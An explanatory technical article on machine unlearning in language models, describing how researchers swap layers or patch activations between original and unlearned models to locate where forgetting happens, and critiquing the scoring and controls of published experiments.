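# Swapping layers between original and unlearned language models to locate forgetting

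## What is an unlearned model, and why compare it with the original layer by layer?

An unlearned language model is one that developers have trained further so that it stops giving certain answers. The unwanted answers might contain a private person's address, passages from a copyrighted novel, or laboratory know-how that would help someone build a weapon. The original model is the same model before this extra training. Both have the same number of layers and weight matrices of the same shapes, so a researcher can replace a layer in one with the corresponding layer from the other. If a lost answer then comes back, the swapped weights were involved in losing it. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hong, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the few direct experiments of this kind on unlearned language models.

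### What the model should lose, and what it should keep

Suppose a model has trained on a page about an invented novelist, Odile Marrant, and completes "Odile Marrant was born in" with "Tartu". The forget set consists of the texts or questions whose content the model should lose, here the page on Marrant or a list of questions about her. The retain set is the rest of the training data, or a sample of it. After unlearning, the model should still answer correctly when asked where other novelists were born or which country Tartu is in.

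The cleanest way to make a model forget Marrant would be to retrain it without her page. The result, called a retain model, is the standard for complete forgetting. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) states that an unlearned model should behave as if the forget set had never been in its training data. A model that refuses every question about Marrant does not meet this standard, because a retain model asked for her birthplace might well guess Paris from her name. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a recent survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), sets a stricter standard for exact unlearning. Because training involves chance, the unlearned weights must follow the same probability distribution as the weights from retraining, and agreement on a finite list of prompts is not enough.

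For a large model, this standard is mostly out of reach. Retraining costs too much, and outside auditors do not have the data, as Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem by inventing the knowledge to be forgotten. They had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions and answers each, and fine-tuned existing models on them. Fine-tuning raised the word overlap between Llama-2-7B's answers and the true answers from 0.36 to 0.98. The task is then to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Making a retain model takes only a second fine-tuning run, from the same pretrained model, without those authors. None of the four unlearning methods that Maini and colleagues tried came close to the retain model. Even with only two authors to forget, a statistical test could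 tell the unlearned models from the retain model.

### Five training methods

The experiments in later sections use five methods, and they differ in what they push on.

Ordinary training lowers a loss, which is the sum of the negative log-probabilities that the model gives to each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Gradient ascent raises that loss on the forget set instead, which lowers the probability of "Tartu". Jang, Yoon and colleagues introduced this method for language models in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) and reported little damage to general ability in their larger models. Zhang and colleagues found much more damage on the TOFU task. Because the loss has no upper limit, training continues to raise it after the answer is gone, and the model ends up producing gibberish.

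Gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. Hong and colleagues use the same name for a version that instead penalises the model when its predictions on a reference text diverge from the original model's.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a way of fitting models to human preferences between pairs of responses. For unlearning, the preferred response can be "I don't know" and the rejected one "Tartu". Training then raises the probability of the first relative to the second, with the original model as the reference point. Negative preference optimization (NPO) drops the preferred response and only penalizes "Tartu". Its loss for each item in the forget set is (2/β) log(1 + r^β), where r is the probability the model now gives the answer divided by the probability the original model gave it, and β is a positive setting. As r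 approaches zero, NPO's updates shrink, which doesn't happen in the same way with gradient ascent. As β approaches zero, this difference disappears and NPO turns into gradient ascent.

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) computes its loss from the model's internal states, not from the answer text. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) describes how training pushes one chosen layer's states for forget-set texts towards a fixed random vector and keeps its states for retain-set texts where they were. The method comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), whose early version used a different target vector and updated only three layers, the chosen one and the two before it. In a model unlearned that way, every other layer is identical to the original's, so swapping it has no effect.

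### Inside a layer

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process as a running sum, called the residual stream. At each token position, the stream starts as the token's vector, and every layer adds to it. Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer). Attention moves information between positions, for example from "Marrant" to the final "in", where the model predicts the next word. The MLP works on one position at a time. If X is the stream entering a layer, A is the output of attention and M is the output of the MLP, the stream leaving the layer is X + A + M. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream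 into a score for every possible next token.

The MLP needs a closer look, because much of the argument about unlearning turns on it. Leaving out small constant terms, its output is

M = f(W_K x) W_V

Here x is the input vector, W_K and W_V are weight matrices, and f is a nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. The first step, f(W_K x), gives n numbers called the MLP coefficients, m₁ to mₙ. The n rows of W_V are called the value vectors, v₁ to vₙ. Multiplying the coefficients by W_V gives the weighted sum m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, so each coefficient sets how much of its value vector the MLP adds to the residual stream.

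To simplify greatly, suppose that a single value vector pushes the prediction towards "Tartu", and that its coefficient is high whenever the text has just mentioned Marrant's birth. Further training could remove the answer by changing the value vector until it no longer points to "Tartu". It could also leave the value vector unchanged and lower the coefficient, so that hardly any of the vector is added to the residual stream. The two resulting models might perform the same on a test.

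The value vectors in this sum are weights, which are fixed once training ends, while the coefficients are activations, which the model computes for each input from W_K and x. Because x depends on earlier layers, a coefficient can fall sharply in a layer even if that layer's weights have not changed. Restoring the original value vectors in an unlearned model swaps weights, but replacing its coefficients with the original model's during a run is activation patching, which changes no weights.

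The idea that value vectors hold facts owes most to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), in which Geva, Schuster and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They treated each row of W_K as a key that responds to certain patterns in the input. For all 160 keys they sampled, human annotators found at least one recognisable pattern in the texts that activated the key most strongly. The evidence for the values was weaker. Geva and colleagues converted each value vector into a ranking of next tokens and checked whether the top token was the word that followed in the key's strongest example. It almost never was in the lower ten layers, but the rate rose to about 3.5% in the upper layers, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. However, in at least 68% of cases the top token of the whole MLP output was not the top token of any single value vector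 in it. If the model does store "Tartu" in its value vectors, it probably stores it across many of them. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of the MLP, which seems the right level of confidence.

Llama models complicate the formula slightly, because they have a gated MLP with three matrices where the older design has two. In the SwiGLU form, one of several in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), the output is

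M = (Swish(W_gate x) ⊗ W_up x) W_down

where Swish is a smooth nonlinear function and ⊗ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Hong and colleagues treat the first two matrices together as the keys. The product inside the brackets then gives the coefficients, and the rows of W_down are the value vectors. The reading carries over well, since the output is still a weighted sum of rows. One detail does change: a gated coefficient can be strongly negative, in which case the layer subtracts its value vector from the stream.

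### Why the layers still fit

For any weight matrix in layer ℓ, the weight change is

ΔW(ℓ) = W_unlearned(ℓ) − W_original(ℓ)

Restoring the original weights in layer ℓ sets the difference between the unlearned and original weights to zero in that layer and keeps the changes in every other layer. The size of this difference is called the update norm. A large update norm does not necessarily mean a large effect, for reasons covered in a later section.

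The subtraction works for any two models with the same architecture, but exchanging layers usually does not. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no preferred set of axes. If you rotate it, and rotate every matrix that touches it to match, the model behaves exactly as before. Nothing therefore makes two training runs from different random starts use the same directions for the same information. A layer from a separately trained model would read its input from directions that carry different information in the new model, and write its output to directions that later layers can't use. This is a fairly safe inference from the architecture, but Elhage and colleagues did not test swaps between models.

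The MLP's output is a sum whose terms can be added in any order, so a model can also hold its keys and value vectors in any order, provided the two match. Moving only the value vectors between two separately trained models would therefore multiply most of them by the wrong coefficients. Order can be a problem even within one model. *Merging Feed-Forward Sublayers for Compressed Transformers* (2025) describes averaging several MLPs from the same network after reordering their units to match.

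An unlearned model avoids both problems because it starts as an exact copy of the original. Training then changes the weights in small steps, so the directions in the residual stream and the order of the MLP units mostly keep their meaning. Hong and colleagues compared the unembedding matrix and the normalization weights before and after unlearning and found cosine similarities above 0.999, where 1 means the same direction. A TOFU retain model should also be compatible with the original because both started from the same pretrained model, but a retain model trained from scratch would not be.

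A hybrid model, with some layers from the original model and some from the unlearned one, may not work, because nobody trained that combination. If gradient ascent has run until the unlearned model writes gibberish, its layers may have changed so much that they no longer work with the original ones. The hybrid may then fail to answer "Tartu" simply because its layers are incompatible.

### What a low score leaves open

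Suppose that after unlearning, a model outputs "I don't know" when asked where Marrant was born, and its score on the forget set has dropped to the level of the retain model. The score doesn't show which weight changes caused this change in behaviour. Training may have rewritten value vectors in the middle of the network, or left them intact and altered the keys, so that the coefficients fall. Attention may no longer carry information from "Marrant" to the position where the model must produce the answer. The last few layers may also suppress an answer that the earlier layers still prepare.

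These possibilities matter to anyone who wants the fact gone. Xu and colleagues distinguish removing knowledge from behavioural suppression, which blocks an output but may leave the knowledge recoverable. They add that a change in the parameters does not by itself show that unlearning succeeded. Scores computed from a model's outputs also miss knowledge that its internal states still hold, so Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) built a measure from those states instead in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*.

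When unlearning trains the whole network, nearly every weight matrix changes at least a little, and most of those changes may have nothing to do with Odile Marrant. Comparing the weights therefore does not show which changes made the model forget her birthplace. A layer swap tests the changes by undoing some and keeping the rest. The researcher restores the original weights in one layer, or part of one, asks the model again where Marrant was born, and measures how far the answer has moved back towards "Tartu".

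## How is a layer swap carried out and scored?

A layer swap involves no training, and copying the weights takes seconds. The researcher picks a set S of layers or modules to restore, then tests the resulting model on questions from the forget set and on unrelated questions. Most of the difficulty lies in choosing S and interpreting the scores.

The idea predates unlearning in language models. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, trained image classifiers, then reset one layer at a time to its random values from before training. They left the other layers as trained and measured the error without retraining. In a network with three hidden layers that recognised handwritten digits, resetting the first layer severely damaged performance, but resetting any one of the later layers had little effect. In an unlearning experiment, the researcher resets a layer to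 its weights in the original model and checks whether the unlearned answer returns.

### Building the hybrid model

Give every weight in the model a switch γ, set to 1 if the weight belongs to S and to 0 if it doesn't. The hybrid model is then

θ_hybrid(S) = θ_unlearned + γ ∘ (θ_original − θ_unlearned)

where θ stands for all the weights and ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, start from the same formula to combine a pretrained model with a fine-tuned one, and then let the switches change from token to token. The term "hybrid model" also appears in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026), for a model that takes a continuous run of layers from one fine-tuned model and the rest from another with the same base.

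The formula gives the unlearned model when S is empty and the original model when S contains everything, so running both cases is a useful check on the code.

The formula also shows that restoration and transplant are two descriptions of one operation. Restoring S in the unlearned model gives the same hybrid as transplanting unlearned weights into everything outside S in the original model, because both results have original weights in S and unlearned weights elsewhere. In a model with 32 layers, restoring layer 12 is the same as transplanting the other 31 unlearned layers into the original.

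The token embeddings, the unembedding matrix and the final normalization belong to no layer. Restoring layer 12 in the unlearned model leaves these weights unlearned, while copying the other 31 unlearned layers into the original model leaves them original. The two hybrids therefore match only if the researcher takes these weights from the same model in both cases. The unembedding and normalization weights had barely changed in the models Hong and colleagues studied, but they caution that even changes this small might affect behaviour.

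In a 32-layer model, restoring one original layer to the unlearned model gives a hybrid with 1 original layer and 31 unlearned ones, while transplanting one unlearned layer into the original model gives the reverse. The two procedures never produce the same hybrid, and you can't infer the results of one from the results of the other.

### The recovery fraction

Let s be a model's average score on the forget set, for instance the probability it gives to the correct answers. The recovery fraction of S is

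R(S) = [s(hybrid) − s(unlearned)] / [s(original) − s(unlearned)]

R(S) is 0 if restoring S changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the original model's score. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, use a similar ratio to score their swaps between base and instruction-tuned models, but they compute it from an internal state rather than the answer. R(S) can also fall below 0 or rise above 1, because a swap can push the score down or past the original's. It is better to report such values than to cut them off. Lee and colleagues limit each layer's ratio to between 0 and 1 in their activation-based measure, and they acknowledge that this makes a model damaged beyond the level of a retain model look the same as one that has forgotten perfectly.

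The order of averaging also affects the result. Sun and colleagues divide for each input and then average the ratios. If the two models score almost the same on a question, the denominator is close to zero and that question can dominate the average. Lee and colleagues avoid this by dropping any layer whose gap is 0.05 or less (in log-probability) and weighting the others by the size of their gap. For a layer swap, the simplest remedy is to average the scores over all questions before dividing.

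### Two layers, two opposite results

In a model with only two layers, A and B, each layer can have its original or unlearned weights, which gives four combinations. The table shows made-up scores for two different unlearned models, where the score is the probability of "Tartu". In one, changing either layer is enough to remove most of that probability. In the other, the answer disappears only if both layers have changed.

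| Layer A | Layer B | Either change is enough | Both changes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | original | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| original | unlearned | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| unlearned | original | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| unlearned | unlearned | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the column where either change is enough, the gap to close is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. Restoring A raises the score from 0.10 to 0.15, a recovery fraction of 0.05/0.80 = 0.0625. Restoring B raises it to 0.20, a recovery fraction of 0.10/0.80 = 0.125. Someone who ran only these two tests might conclude that neither layer contributes much to the forgetting.

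The same two hybrids support the opposite conclusion when viewed as transplants of one unlearned layer into the original model. Inserting unlearned B alone lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.15, and inserting unlearned A alone lowers it to 0.20. Restoring one layer recovers little of the score here because the other unlearned layer still blocks the answer.

When forgetting requires changes to both layers, restoring A gives a recovery fraction of 0.94 and restoring B gives 0.875. Both layers look decisive when restored, but putting either unlearned layer into the original model lowers its score by at most 0.10.

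Recovery fractions also aren't additive. The fractions from restoring each layer alone sum to 0.19 in one column and 1.81 in the other, although restoring both layers together gives 1 in each. A statement such as "layer B carries 12.5% of the forgetting" therefore has no clear meaning.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the same asymmetry with logic gates. If an output needs both component A and component B, repairing one of them in a broken run does nothing, but breaking either in a healthy run destroys the output. If either component is enough, repairing one restores the output and breaking one does nothing. They add that a repair tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while a break tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. They discuss activations, but the same logic applies to weights. When unlearning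 trains every layer at once, it pushes each layer away from the answer, so redundant changes seem quite likely, which is a reason to run transplants as well as restorations.

Something like the AND pattern appears in a model changed by ordinary fine-tuning rather than unlearning. In *Represented but misread* (2026), restoring the base model's attention weights in the first eight layers of a fine-tuned Apertus model (an open language model) raised a discrimination score by 0.17. Restoring the base model's MLP weights instead raised it by 0.18, and restoring both raised it by 0.59, well over the sum of 0.35. The 95% interval for attention alone ran from −0.06 to 0.40, so the exact size of the surplus is uncertain.

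Zhang, Bengio and Singer found the opposite pattern. In a digit classifier with five hidden layers, they could reset any single layer after the first with little harm, but resetting all of those layers together ruined the network's performance. They could still reset about half the layers at once by choosing every other layer. A layer that looks dispensable when reset alone may be dispensable only while its neighbours keep their trained weights.

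### What to count as a score

The recovery fraction depends on the score used to compute it. For example, if restoring B raises the probability of "Tartu" from 0.10 to 0.20, the recovery fraction is 0.125 when measured in probability. Measured in log-probability, it is ln(0.20/0.10) / ln(0.90/0.10), or about 0.32.

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, because each component adds to them roughly linearly. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Accuracy is even cruder. If one layer lifts "Tartu" from rank 500 to rank 2 and another then moves it to rank 1, only the second raises accuracy. For a search through many layers, they advise a continuous score, preferably the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one.

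That difference grows if the right answer's logit rises or the wrong answer's falls, so a swap that only damages the model can raise it. This matters for unlearned models. If unlearning has trained a model to begin its reply with "I don't know", and a swap disrupts that habit, the gap between "Tartu" and the refusal will narrow even though the model has recovered nothing about Marrant. Checking the two logits separately shows which one changed.

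The choice of which words to score also matters, because much of an answer such as "Odile Marrant was born in Tartu" is predictable from the question, and a score over the whole sentence stays high even after the fact is gone. Lee and colleagues score only the words that carry the fact. They supply the correct text before each of these words, so that every model gets the same context and differences in phrasing don't affect the result.

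### Which sets to try

A model with 32 layers allows 32 single-layer restorations and 32 single-layer transplants. There are also 496 possible pairs of layers, and about 4.3 billion (2³²) subsets in total. If scoring one hybrid takes a minute, the single restorations take about half an hour, the pairs about eight hours, and all the subsets more than 8,000 years. Every experiment therefore tests only a small selection of hybrids, and its result depends on which ones are selected.

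Swapping single layers is the natural place to start, but it can miss changes that act together, as the example shows. A sliding window restores several neighbouring layers at once, such as layers 1 to 5, then 2 to 6. Hong and colleagues used windows of five. In a 32-layer model, that makes 28 hybrids, which is hardly more work than swapping single layers, and small effects become easier to see.

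Patching a window of several layers together can exaggerate their effect. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared windows with single layers on factual questions in GPT-2 XL, patching activations rather than weights. For each window, they also patched its layers one by one and added up the effects. Windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers produced peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as these sums. Patching one layer at a time showed only a weak peak. Zhang and Nanda advise trying single layers first, using windows if the single-layer effects are small, and reading a window's score as the joint effect of all its layers. In a plot of five-layer windows, a peak at layer 20 therefore reflects the joint effect of layers 18 to 22.

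Restoring a prefix means restoring layers 1 to k for increasing values of k. This takes no more runs than restoring single layers, and the curve should end at or near the original model's score. The rise when a layer is added depends on the order in which layers are restored, so it is not a reliable measure of that layer's contribution. In the two-layer example where either change is enough, restoring A first and then B credits A with 0.06 and B with 0.94. Starting from the top, with B first, credits B with 0.125 and A with 0.875. Running both directions takes little extra compute and would reveal this dependence on order.

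Swaps can also use larger blocks of layers. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) puts whole blocks from a fine-tuned model into its base model and vice versa, which takes only a few runs.

Researchers can also swap parts of a layer. They can swap attention and the MLP separately, or split the MLP further into keys and value vectors. Sun and colleagues swap individual attention heads and MLP neurons. For each neuron, they move its column in each of the two input matrices together with its row in the output matrix, which is its value vector. This keeps the pattern that activates the neuron matched to what the neuron writes. Moving only the value vector tests the narrower idea that unlearning changed what the MLP writes rather than when it writes it.

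Swapping a model in small pieces takes a long time. On three consumer graphics cards, Sun and colleagues needed about 25 hours to swap every neuron of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model one at a time, and about 20 days for a 13-billion-parameter one. They also tried estimating the effect of every swap without performing any, by multiplying each weight's change by the gradient of the score and adding up the products. This took 28 seconds on the larger model, but only 49% of the top 1,000 neurons it picked there were among the top 1,000 from the real swaps, compared with 80% on the smaller model. The estimate is useful for making a shortlist, but real swaps are still needed to confirm it.

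### Why patching an activation is a different experiment

Activation patching leaves the weights unchanged. The researcher saves some of a model's internal state during one run, then uses it to overwrite the corresponding state in a second run. Usually, both runs use the same model with different prompts, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". To study unlearning, the researcher instead gives the original and unlearned models the same question and inserts the state saved from one into the other.

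The result of patching an activation is hard to attribute to one layer because, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress, a component patched in layer N already reflects the healthy versions of all the layers below. For example, if the original model has retrieved "Tartu" by layer 12, its residual stream after layer 20 contains that answer. Copying this state into the unlearned model may bring the answer back even if layer 20 had no part in the knowledge or the forgetting. Restoring the weights of layer 20 instead brings in nothing from the original's other layers, since the restored layer takes its input from the 19 unlearned layers below it.

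Overwriting the whole residual stream after layer k with the original model's, at every token position, gives the same output as restoring the original embeddings and layers 1 to k, because the later unlearned layers receive the same input either way. Restoring the weights of layer k alone can give a different result. In the two-layer example where either change is enough, patching the stream after B brings the score to 0.90, a recovery fraction of 1, while restoring the weights of B alone gives 0.125.

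Nief and colleagues make the related objection that overwriting a state erases what the receiving model had computed up to that point, so you can't tell whether a component was retrieving information or passing it along. A weight swap leaves those earlier computations in place and changes only what one component does with them.

In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a Llama model fine-tuned on all the TOFU authors and a retain model trained without 5% of them. On its own, the retain model predicted 61% of the answer tokens about the missing authors. It predicted all of them when one of its vectors, the state at the final position in one layer, was replaced with the corresponding vector from the fully trained model. The retain model had these facts nowhere in its weights and only had to decode them from the vector, so an answer that returns after patching is not evidence that the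 receiving model still had it stored in its weights.

The choice between activation patching and weight swaps can also change which parts of a model look important. Sun and colleagues applied both to the task of following an instruction to answer in capital letters, and scored them the same way. Activation patching identified mainly attention heads in the middle layers, while weight swaps pointed more to neurons in early layers, and the two rankings had little overlap. Disabling a few of the heads chosen by activation patching badly hurt performance, yet putting those heads' tuned weights into the base model recovered little. Sun and colleagues conclude that the heads route a signal that other components create. This seems reasonable, though it depends on their particular internal measure of whether a model is following the instruction.

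Unlike a weight swap, activation patching can act at a single token position, and it can replace the MLP coefficients without changing any weights. Hong and colleagues therefore mix the two methods. They restore value vectors by swapping weights, patch coefficients and attention outputs as activations, and report all the results on one scale, their Knowledge Recovery Score. Of the curves they plot together, only the one for value vectors comes from a weight swap.

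Neither method isolates a layer from the layers after it. Restoring a layer changes the input to all later layers, so their outputs may change even though their weights haven't. R(S) measures the total effect of a swap, including these changes in later layers.

### Controls

Every forget-set score should be accompanied by the score on unrelated questions. If putting an unlearned layer into the original model makes it lose both "Tartu" and the capital of France, the layer has done general damage, and the loss of "Tartu" shows little about forgetting. Restorations need the same check because gradient ascent can damage a model so badly that restoring almost any layer improves all its answers, including Marrant's birthplace. Hong and colleagues prepared 50 unrelated questions per concept, but used them to measure the side effects of unlearning, not to check their partly restored models.

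Fluency needs a separate test because a model can answer multiple-choice questions correctly and still write gibberish. Measuring the average loss on ordinary text will catch most failures, and reading a few dozen of the model's answers will catch more.

Any swap of the same size might have had the same effect, so a control swaps randomly chosen modules containing the same number of weights. These random sets have to exclude the modules under test, which is easy to get wrong. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) describes swaps of attention patterns, which are activations rather than weights, between versions of a model that differ in how strongly hints in the prompt sway their answers. Swapping a middle band of layers in the Tulu model gave transfer scores of 0.72 and 0.73 in the two directions. In a first run of the random controls, a programming error made six of the eight random sets overlap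 the layers of interest. Ten sets that avoided those layers gave scores between −0.29 and 0.14. Given that spread, a recovery fraction of 0.1 from a single restoration could easily be noise.

Random sets of layers used for comparison should match the tested set in depth as well as size. Zhang and Nanda point out that the first MLP in GPT-2 has a large influence on the output whatever the task, so swapping an early layer will tend to score higher than swapping a random late one for reasons unrelated to forgetting.

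The last control is the retain model, whose score shows how well a model can do without the knowledge. Kim and colleagues' retain model got 61% of the tokens right without having seen the authors, presumably because many tokens are common words or follow from the text before them. Suppose an original model gets everything right on the same test, an unlearned model gets 10%, and restoring one layer brings it up to 61%. The recovery fraction is 0.57, so more than half the lost accuracy has returned, but the model still scores no better than one that never had the knowledge. The restored layer may only have repaired the model's ability to make ordinary guesses. Replacing the unlearned score with the retain model's score in both places in the formula gives a recovery fraction of 0, which describes the result better.

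Outside benchmarks such as TOFU, there is usually no retain model to supply this floor. Lee and colleagues tested their activation-based measure without one. Across 150 unlearned models, the ranking from most to least thoroughly unlearned hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.994, but the scale no longer had a fixed point marking complete forgetting. Similarly, a swap experiment without a retain model can show that restoring one layer brings back more than restoring another, but not how much of the recovery is knowledge that the model was supposed to lose.

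## What comes back when parts of an unlearned model are restored?

Hong and colleagues put the original value vectors back into unlearned versions of two 7-billion-parameter models, and the models' outputs barely changed. When they instead patched in the MLP coefficients that the original model computes in its last few layers, the outputs returned most of the way to the original model's. They conclude that unlearning leaves the stored knowledge in place and changes how the model retrieves it, mainly through the MLPs in the final layers. Their evidence supports the claim about stored knowledge fairly well for the last few layers, but less well for the rest of the network. The evidence for the claim about the final MLPs is weaker because the experiment swaps activations rather than weights.

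### Forty unlearned models

The two models, LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B, each have 32 layers. Hong and colleagues chose ten well-known concepts for each model, such as Harry Potter and Amazon Alexa for LLaMA, and eBay and diabetes for OLMo. They wanted to undo learning from pretraining, so they took the unlearning texts from Dolma, OLMo's pretraining data, and from RedPajama, a public replica of LLaMA's. They used 6,000 passages per concept, averaging about 1,500 words for LLaMA and 2,300 for OLMo. They unlearned each concept separately, once with DPO and once with gradient difference, producing 40 unlearned models.

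This task is more realistic than TOFU, where each invented author appears only in 20 questions and answers, because text about Harry Potter is all over the web. That also means there is no retain model to show how well LLaMA would do on these questions if it had never been trained on text about him.

Hong and colleagues considered that a model could stop answering because of changes to its MLP coefficients, its value vectors or its attention outputs. They undid one of these changes at a time, in windows of five neighbouring layers. They restored the value vectors by swapping weights, copying the original W_V matrices into the unlearned model. To restore the coefficients, they ran the original model on the same text, saved its coefficients, and wrote them over the unlearned model's during its run. They restored the attention outputs in the same way, and in a fourth set of runs they patched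 coefficients and attention outputs together.

In their released code, *Dissecting FT Unlearning*, the original model first answers each question in up to 30 tokens. The code then feeds the question and that answer to every other model and compares each model's logits with the original's over the answer tokens, so partly restored models never generate their own answers. The code centres a five-layer window on each layer in turn and cuts it off at the ends of the network, so the last point on each curve covers only three layers.

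The code also skips the prediction of the first answer token. A model's logits at one position predict the token at the next, so the model makes this prediction at the last position of the question, and the comparison starts after that. The code also undercounts the answer tokens for shorter questions, because it subtracts their padding (filler tokens that bring all questions in a batch to the same length). For a question eight tokens shorter than the longest one, it skips eight more predictions. If the published scores came from this code, they are weak evidence about answers that open with the fact, such as a bare "Tartu". A reply that begins "Odile Marrant was born in" would be less affected.

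### The Knowledge Recovery Score

Hong and colleagues score each run with

KRS = 1 − L(restored) / L(unlearned)

L(unlearned) is the mean squared difference between the unlearned model's logits and the original's, and L(restored) is the same quantity after the restoration or patch. A score of 0 means the logits are no closer to the original's than before, and 1 means they match exactly. The score is negative if the restoration or patch moves the logits further from the original's.

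The KRS equals the recovery fraction R(S) when the model's score s is minus the squared difference between its logits and the original model's, which gives the original a score of 0. Because the differences are squared, the KRS overstates how much of the logit gap a partial repair closes. A repair that closes a fraction r of every gap gets a KRS of 1 − (1 − r)², so a KRS of 0.8 corresponds to closing about 55% of each gap, and a KRS of 0.4 to closing about 23%.

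The released code computes this ratio for each question, then averages over questions, concepts and finally the two unlearning methods. Tiny denominators on individual questions can therefore distort the result. Averaging over methods also hides any difference between DPO and gradient difference, which matters because there is no strong reason to expect them to change the same layers.

### What the repairs recovered

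For the first column of scores, Hong and colleagues restored part of the unlearned model and let the restored part affect the rest. For the second, they held the parts they were not testing at their unlearned values.

| Part replaced | Kind of swap | KRS, other parts free | KRS, other parts frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | weights | below 0.001 in every window | still very small |
| Attention outputs | activations | above 0.3 from about layer 15, above 0.4 from about layer 27 | at most about 0.08 (LLaMA) and 0.2 (OLMo) |
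| MLP coefficients | activations | 0.8 or more in the last two or three layers | 0.8 or more in the last three layers |
| Coefficients and attention outputs | activations | peak above 0.9 | no result |

The frozen runs control for a side effect of patching. Patching an attention output in layer 20 changes the input to every later MLP, so the coefficients in those MLPs also partly recover, which raises the attention patch's score. Freezing the later coefficients removes most of that increase. The score for late coefficients hardly changes when the other parts are frozen, which Hong and colleagues take as confirmation that the late coefficients account for most of the recovery.

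They also say that the layers where the scores start to rise match an earlier account of factual recall, in which MLPs retrieve a fact in the middle layers and attention extracts it later. Their numbers don't fit that order very well, because attention outputs start to help at about layer 15 and coefficients only at about layer 20.

### Do the final MLPs carry the forgetting?

Like any patched activation, the original coefficients depend on what earlier layers computed. If unlearning had altered only layer 10, the late MLPs would still produce different coefficients because their input had changed, and patching in the original ones would still score well. A good score could also mean that unlearning changed the late MLPs' own weights.

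A little algebra separates the two possible causes. A layer's coefficients are f(W_K x), so the change that unlearning makes to them is

m_orig − m_unl = [f(W_orig x_orig) − f(W_orig x_unl)] + [f(W_orig x_unl) − f(W_unl x_unl)]

where W stands for the layer's key matrix and x for its input. The first bracket is the part of the change that comes from a different input, and earlier layers are responsible for it. The second comes from changes to the keys in the layer itself. Patching the coefficients repairs both at once. Restoring the key matrix as weights would repair only the second, and Hong and colleagues never did that.

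Freezing the other parts doesn't fix the problem. It prevents later layers from adding to a patch's effect, but the patched coefficients still come from a run of the whole original model, so they reflect the computations of its earlier layers.

If anything, the frozen runs count against the claim. Patched attention outputs scored above 0.4 when the MLPs after them could respond, but only about 0.08 or 0.2 when those MLPs were frozen. The MLPs that made up the difference still had their unlearned weights, yet with a better input they produced coefficients that moved the output back towards the original model's. So at least part of the fall in the late coefficients seems to come from the late MLPs' inputs rather than their weights. The scores don't show how large that part is, because recovery fractions are not additive.

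Work on TOFU models points in the same direction. Kim and colleagues' retain model could decode facts it had never learned. They also looked for the depth at which a model has finished forming each forgotten token, so that the remaining layers only read it out. This depth varied widely between tokens, but for most facts the last three layers of a 32-layer model are probably part of the readout. Sun and colleagues use only weight swaps to attribute a behaviour to particular parameters.

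The finding that unlearning modifies the coefficients in the final layers came from patching activations, while restoring parameters produced the scores below 0.001. Later papers have already started to blur this distinction. Lee and colleagues, for example, attribute the finding about coefficients to parameter restoration.

The missing experiment would restore only the key matrices (in LLaMA, the gate and up matrices) in the last three layers of an unlearned model and leave everything else unchanged. If the KRS stays near 0.8, the weights of the final MLPs cause the forgetting. If it drops to near zero, either the cause is in earlier layers, or both causes are present and each is enough on its own. The experiment requires no training, because *Dissecting FT Unlearning* links to the unlearned models.

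There is some reason to expect that key matrices matter. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) reports that the first matrices of the MLP, and the gate matrix in gated MLPs, are the most effective to train for unlearning. Training the value vectors tends to disrupt general performance and adds little to the forgetting. The paper suggests this is because only the first matrices can switch an MLP neuron off, and once it is off, further training no longer updates its weights, so the model can't easily relearn. But this is evidence about where a designer should intervene, and DPO and gradient difference, applied to the whole network, may make their changes elsewhere.

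### A score over the whole vocabulary

LLaMA 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and the KRS gives the right answer no more weight than any other token. Suppose that unlearning lowers the logit of "Tartu" by 5 and shifts each of the other 31,999 logits by 1. The squared differences add up to 25 + 31,999 = 32,024. A repair that restores only the logit of "Tartu" gets a KRS of 25/32,024, or about 0.0008, while one that restores every logit except that of "Tartu" gets 0.999. The first repair multiplies the odds of "Tartu" by about 148, but its score is still below 0.001, like every score for restored value vectors.

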